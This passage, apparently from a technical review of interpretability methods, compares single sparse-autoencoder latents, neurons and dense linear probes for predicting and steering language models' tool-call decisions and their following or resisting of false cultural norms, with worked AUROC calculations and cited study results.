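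In tool-call experiments, it's easy to mistake damaged output for a decision to answer directly. If any response that begins with ordinary text counts as a direct answer, gibberish counts too, and almost any strong steering will seem to stop calls. It's therefore important to check that the direct answers make sense and that the calls are well formed, with suitable arguments. Arad and colleagues use perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, and choose the steering strength that best balances the steering effect against perplexity.

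Some of the strengths should be within the latent's normal range, up to its maximum activation on ordinary prompts. A real effect should usually grow with strength over that range. In Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study, the average effect on the margin grew with strength, but the effect grew steadily across the three strengths for only 51.8% of latent-question pairs.

The control should be many random latents from the same layer, edited on the same tokens. For steering, every edit can be the same size. For ablation, the size of the edit is $z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, so the random latents need similar activations on the same trials and should be active about as often. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not match their random latents this closely. When they adjusted for the size of the edit and other differences, the selected latents kept a clear advantage only for edits on the answer options. A candidate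 with a larger effect than all 99 matched latents has a p-value of 0.01.

The last step is to repeat the interventions with different wordings, with the actions in the opposite order and, where possible, with their names swapped. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a latent that promotes cooperation should make "green" more likely when green means cooperation and "blue" more likely when blue does. If it makes "green" more likely both times, it affects the choice of word rather than the choice to cooperate.

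## Is the decision carried by single latents or by many?

Ranking latents one at a time works when at least one latent can predict the choice by itself. If the evidence of a coming tool call is spread thinly over many latents, each of them gets only a mediocre score.

Suppose ten latents are each active on 65% of calls and 35% of direct answers, independently of one another within each group. Each has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.30/2 = 0.65. In a search of 16,384 latents with 50 trials per action, some latents unrelated to the choice would score higher than that by chance.

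Now score each trial by how many of the ten latents are active. Let $K_C$ be the count on a random call and $K_D$ the count on a random direct answer. The call has the higher count exactly when $K_C + (10 - K_D)$ is more than 10. This sum behaves like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(S > 10) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S = 10) \approx 0.878 + 0.034 \approx 0.91, \qquad S \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(20,\ 0.65)$$

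The gain depends on the latents making different mistakes. If $n$ latents have the same Cohen's $d$ and any two have a correlation of $r$ within each group, their sum has

$$d_n = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the AUROC in the example would be only about 0.77. With a correlation of 1, ten latents would do no better than one.

### Following or resisting a stated norm

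In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) compared single latents with whole activations on a model's choice to follow or resist a false social norm. Each prompt describes a situation in a named country and states a norm that is false there, such as that people in Indonesia open gifts as soon as they receive them. In this example, the model follows the norm if it advises the host to open the gift at once, and resists if it advises waiting. Two other language models judged the written answers, so the labels record what the model did.

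Arif and colleagues applied publicly released SAEs to the activation at the token where the answer begins. They chose latents on some records and tested them on others. The figures are AUROCs for predicting resistance. They first replaced each record's score with its rank among records from the same country, so that differences between countries would not raise the AUROCs.

| Model | Word counts of the prompt | Best single latent | Linear probe on the whole activation |
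|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, from layer 34 on | 0.68 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.91–0.92 |

The choice is concentrated in a few latents only in Qwen. The search picked the same Qwen latent in every cross-validation round, although no single latent scored above 0.61 before layer 30. In Llama and Gemma, the best latent predicted resistance slightly worse than the prompt's word counts did. All the active latents together scored 0.72 in Llama and 0.79 in Gemma, so a search for one decision latent would have missed much of the information about the choice in those models' SAEs.

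Arif and colleagues compared the Qwen latent's activity under false and true norms to find out what it tracks. When the norm was false, the latent, at layer 34, was active on 89% of the answers that resisted the norm and 37% of the rest. When the norm was true, the latent was active on 65% of the answers that departed from the norm and 17% of those that followed it. A latent that detected false norms should be mostly inactive when the norm is true, so they conclude that this one tracks whether the model is about to depart from what the prompt states.

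That is good evidence for a decision latent, but the latent tracks the decision only loosely. Qwen follows true norms about 95% of the time, so roughly five in six of the latent's activations under a true norm came before answers that followed it. The latent was also active on 12% of prompts that named a country but gave no norm to depart from.

Llama and Gemma represent the choice, even without a good latent for it. Arif and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model followed true norms, then tested them on false norms, where following means giving the opposite kind of answer. The average AUROC was 0.74 for Llama, 0.79 for Gemma and 0.88 for Qwen. A probe on word counts scored below 0.5 for all three, so wording is an unlikely explanation.

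The Qwen latent predicted the choice far better than it controlled it. Arif and colleagues edited the latent during 200 answers. Without any edit, 46.2% of these answers resisted the false norm.

| Edit to Qwen | Answers that resisted |
|---|---|
| Resistance latent off | 46.2% |
| Resistance latent on | 49.5% |
| Resistance latent on, at three times the strength | 49.5% |
| Random latent on | 46.0% |
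| Random latent on, at three times the strength | 44.8% |

Switching on a latent that is active when Qwen follows the norm had almost no effect either. The edits changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers, so they did affect the output. The choice could also be changed. When Arif and colleagues erased the norm from Qwen's activations after layer 24, resistance rose from 47.0% to 76.5%. Erasing it after layer 36 raised resistance by only 7.5 points. Qwen had probably extracted most of the relevant information from the norm by layer 34, and the latent may reflect a choice that many other directions also carry.

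### Few neurons suffice, and so do many others

Ke and colleagues found that very few units can predict tool misuse, but their units were neurons rather than SAE latents. A neuron is one of the model's own units inside an MLP. It has an activation $a_i$ and a fixed output vector $v_i$, and the MLP's output is exactly

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, v_i$$

This sum resembles an SAE's decoder, but it is exact because the neurons are part of the model's own computation. Neurons' activations can also be negative, and most are non-zero on any token, because no sparsity penalty like an SAE's pushes them to zero.

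The study covered six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families and three kinds of error: calling a tool when none of the available ones fits, failing to call a needed tool, and calling a suitable tool with wrong arguments. For the first two, Ke and colleagues ran each prompt eight times and kept only those where the model always or never made the error, which removes the closest decisions.

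| Error | Smallest sufficient set of neurons | Neurons in the working detectors | AUROC of the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing call | 1–2 | 10–110 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Unnecessary call | 2–16 | 21–107 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Wrong arguments | about 128 | 255–742 | 0.86–0.90 |

Some of this success may come from detecting whether the prompt offered any tools. Qwen3-4B made unnecessary calls on 53.4% of 88 test prompts that offered no tools, but on only 1.1% of 89 prompts that offered one unsuitable tool. With those counts, a readout that only detected an empty tool list would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The detector's 0.99 is well above that, but this difference between the prompts makes the classification much easier than it looks. The neurons that best predicted missing calls in the same model were all in the second half of its layers, mostly close to the output, so they may track the next word.

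The choice is spread across many neurons rather than carried by one or two. For unnecessary calls in Qwen3-4B, 45 selected neurons had an AUROC of 0.996, while ten random sets of 45, drawn from the same layers in the same proportions, averaged 0.989. When Ke and colleagues refitted a probe over all the layers and changed only the random seed, just 12 of its top 100 neurons for unnecessary calls stayed in the top 100. The signal is so redundant that almost any few dozen neurons are enough to detect it, so a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set finds one of many that would work.

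The interventions fit this account. Editing the neurons with the largest probe weights changed behaviour no more than control edits did. Ke and colleagues did change behaviour by steering with one direction per layer, built from 13,440 neurons in Qwen3-4B. These directions cut unnecessary tool calls from 27.1% to 0.6%, compared with an average of 16.7% for directions built from random neurons. But they also reduced correct calls on prompts that required a tool, from 75.6% to 51.1%, so they seem to suppress tool calls in general.

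### How an SAE can lack a decision latent

The model could still have a compact representation of the choice even if every latent scores low, because the SAE may have lost that representation or split it across several latents.

First, the choice may lie in the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance in a model's activations can entirely miss a direction that accounts for 1% of that variance. This is more likely for weak signals, because the sparsity penalty can push them to zero, as in the theorem by Ma and colleagues.

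In Llama and Gemma, Arif and colleagues found that the SAE's reconstruction error was larger than the variation between records at almost every layer, so using the average activation for every record would have given a smaller error. The latents still held most of the information about resistance, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.79 against 0.78 and 0.83 for the whole activation. This is possible because an error that is the same on every record adds to the total without hiding differences between records. A more direct check is to train one probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and another on the error $e$. If only the second predicts the action, the SAE has lost the information about the choice, and no ranking of its latents can recover it.

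Feature splitting divides information among latents without removing it. If an SAE splits calls evenly among ten latents that are never active before direct answers, each has an AUROC of only 0.55, lower than the 0.65 of the weak latents in the first example. Both kinds of latent rank low by AUROC, but the split latents have a precision of 100%, compared with 65% for the weak ones. Adding the ten split latents together gives a perfect AUROC. The results for Llama and Gemma could come from either pattern, so they don't prove that the models themselves spread the choice over many directions.

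Absorption also lowers scores. Suppose 40% of tool calls go to the calculator, and the calculator latent has absorbed the general tool-calling direction. Then the general latent can score at most 0.80 and the calculator latent at most 0.70.

The general latent is zero on the calculator trials, but its direction is still present in the model's activation $x$. We can look for it by scoring each trial by the dot product $x^\top d_i$, where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and comparing this score with the latent's activation $z_i$. If the dot product separates calls from direct answers much better than $z_i$ does, the encoder is probably switching the latent off on trials where its direction is present. The dot product also picks up anything else that overlaps with $d_i$, so it needs the same wording controls as any other score.

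### What a dense baseline adds

A linear probe takes the whole activation as input, but its output depends only on $w^\top x$, the activation's position along one direction. A choice can therefore lie along one direction in the model and still be spread over many latents, if no decoder direction is close to it. The tool-call results make this plausible, since adding one vector raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from 7% to 82%. But a probe can also combine several signals, such as the difficulty of the sum and the suitability of the tool, so a high score alone doesn't establish that the model uses one direction.

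The difference-in-means direction, which several of the tool-call studies used for steering, has a direct connection to the latents' mean differences. Averaging the SAE's reconstruction over each group gives

$$\delta = \bar{x}_C - \bar{x}_D = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i + (\bar{e}_C - \bar{e}_D)$$

so latent $i$ accounts for the share

$$\frac{\Delta_i\,(d_i^\top \delta)}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

of the squared length of $\delta$. The shares of all the latents and the error add up to 1, although some can be negative. For example, if $\delta$ has length 2, a latent with a mean difference of 1.5 and a unit-length decoder direction at a cosine similarity of 0.8 to $\delta$ accounts for 60%. If the largest share is 1%, the difference is spread out in this SAE, and a large share for the error means the SAE has missed much of it. The calculation works for activations at the last token but not for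 maxima over several tokens.

How well the direction works depends on the two groups used to build it. Arif and colleagues built one from the average difference between false and true norms, after subtracting the separate effects of the norm and the country, without using the models' answers. It predicted resistance with an AUROC of about 0.58 in Llama and Gemma and 0.73 in Qwen, well below their probes trained on the answers. Registering a conflict is evidently different from acting on it, at least in Llama and Gemma.

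Dense baselines, such as probes, need the same wording controls as latents. Guo and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their prompts together mostly picked up differences in prompt length and in the answers. Comparing a stratified latent with an unstratified probe would make the latent look worse than it is.

A sparse readout can outperform a dense probe because it overfits less, so a dense probe's score is not an upper limit on what the activations can predict. Ke and colleagues trained a dense probe on 94,720 numbers per prompt to predict whether a tool was necessary, with only 900 training prompts. Its AUROC was 0.9998 on those prompts and 0.880 on new ones. A detector with 151 neurons reached 0.934 on the same new prompts.

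Dense probes usually beat the best single latent, and not only in language models. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the study's validation criteria for that task.

An early and influential comparison came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*. They tested ways of detecting 500 concepts in text, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The average AUROCs were:

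| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE latent with the best AUROC on labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 |

Choosing latents by AUROC instead of by their descriptions closed nearly all of the gap between SAEs and dense methods, although the result was barely better than counting words. This did not help with steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, latents chosen by AUROC scored 0.157, those chosen by description scored 0.165, and difference-in-means directions scored 0.239. The concepts tested were properties of a text, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, so the benchmark provides only indirect evidence about choices between actions.

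SAEs did better on the steering half of the benchmark in more recent work. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, dropped those with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than simply prompting the model. The method succeeds partly because it keeps topics for which the SAE has a good latent. Someone studying tool calls starts with a particular choice the model makes, and the SAE may have no good latent for it.
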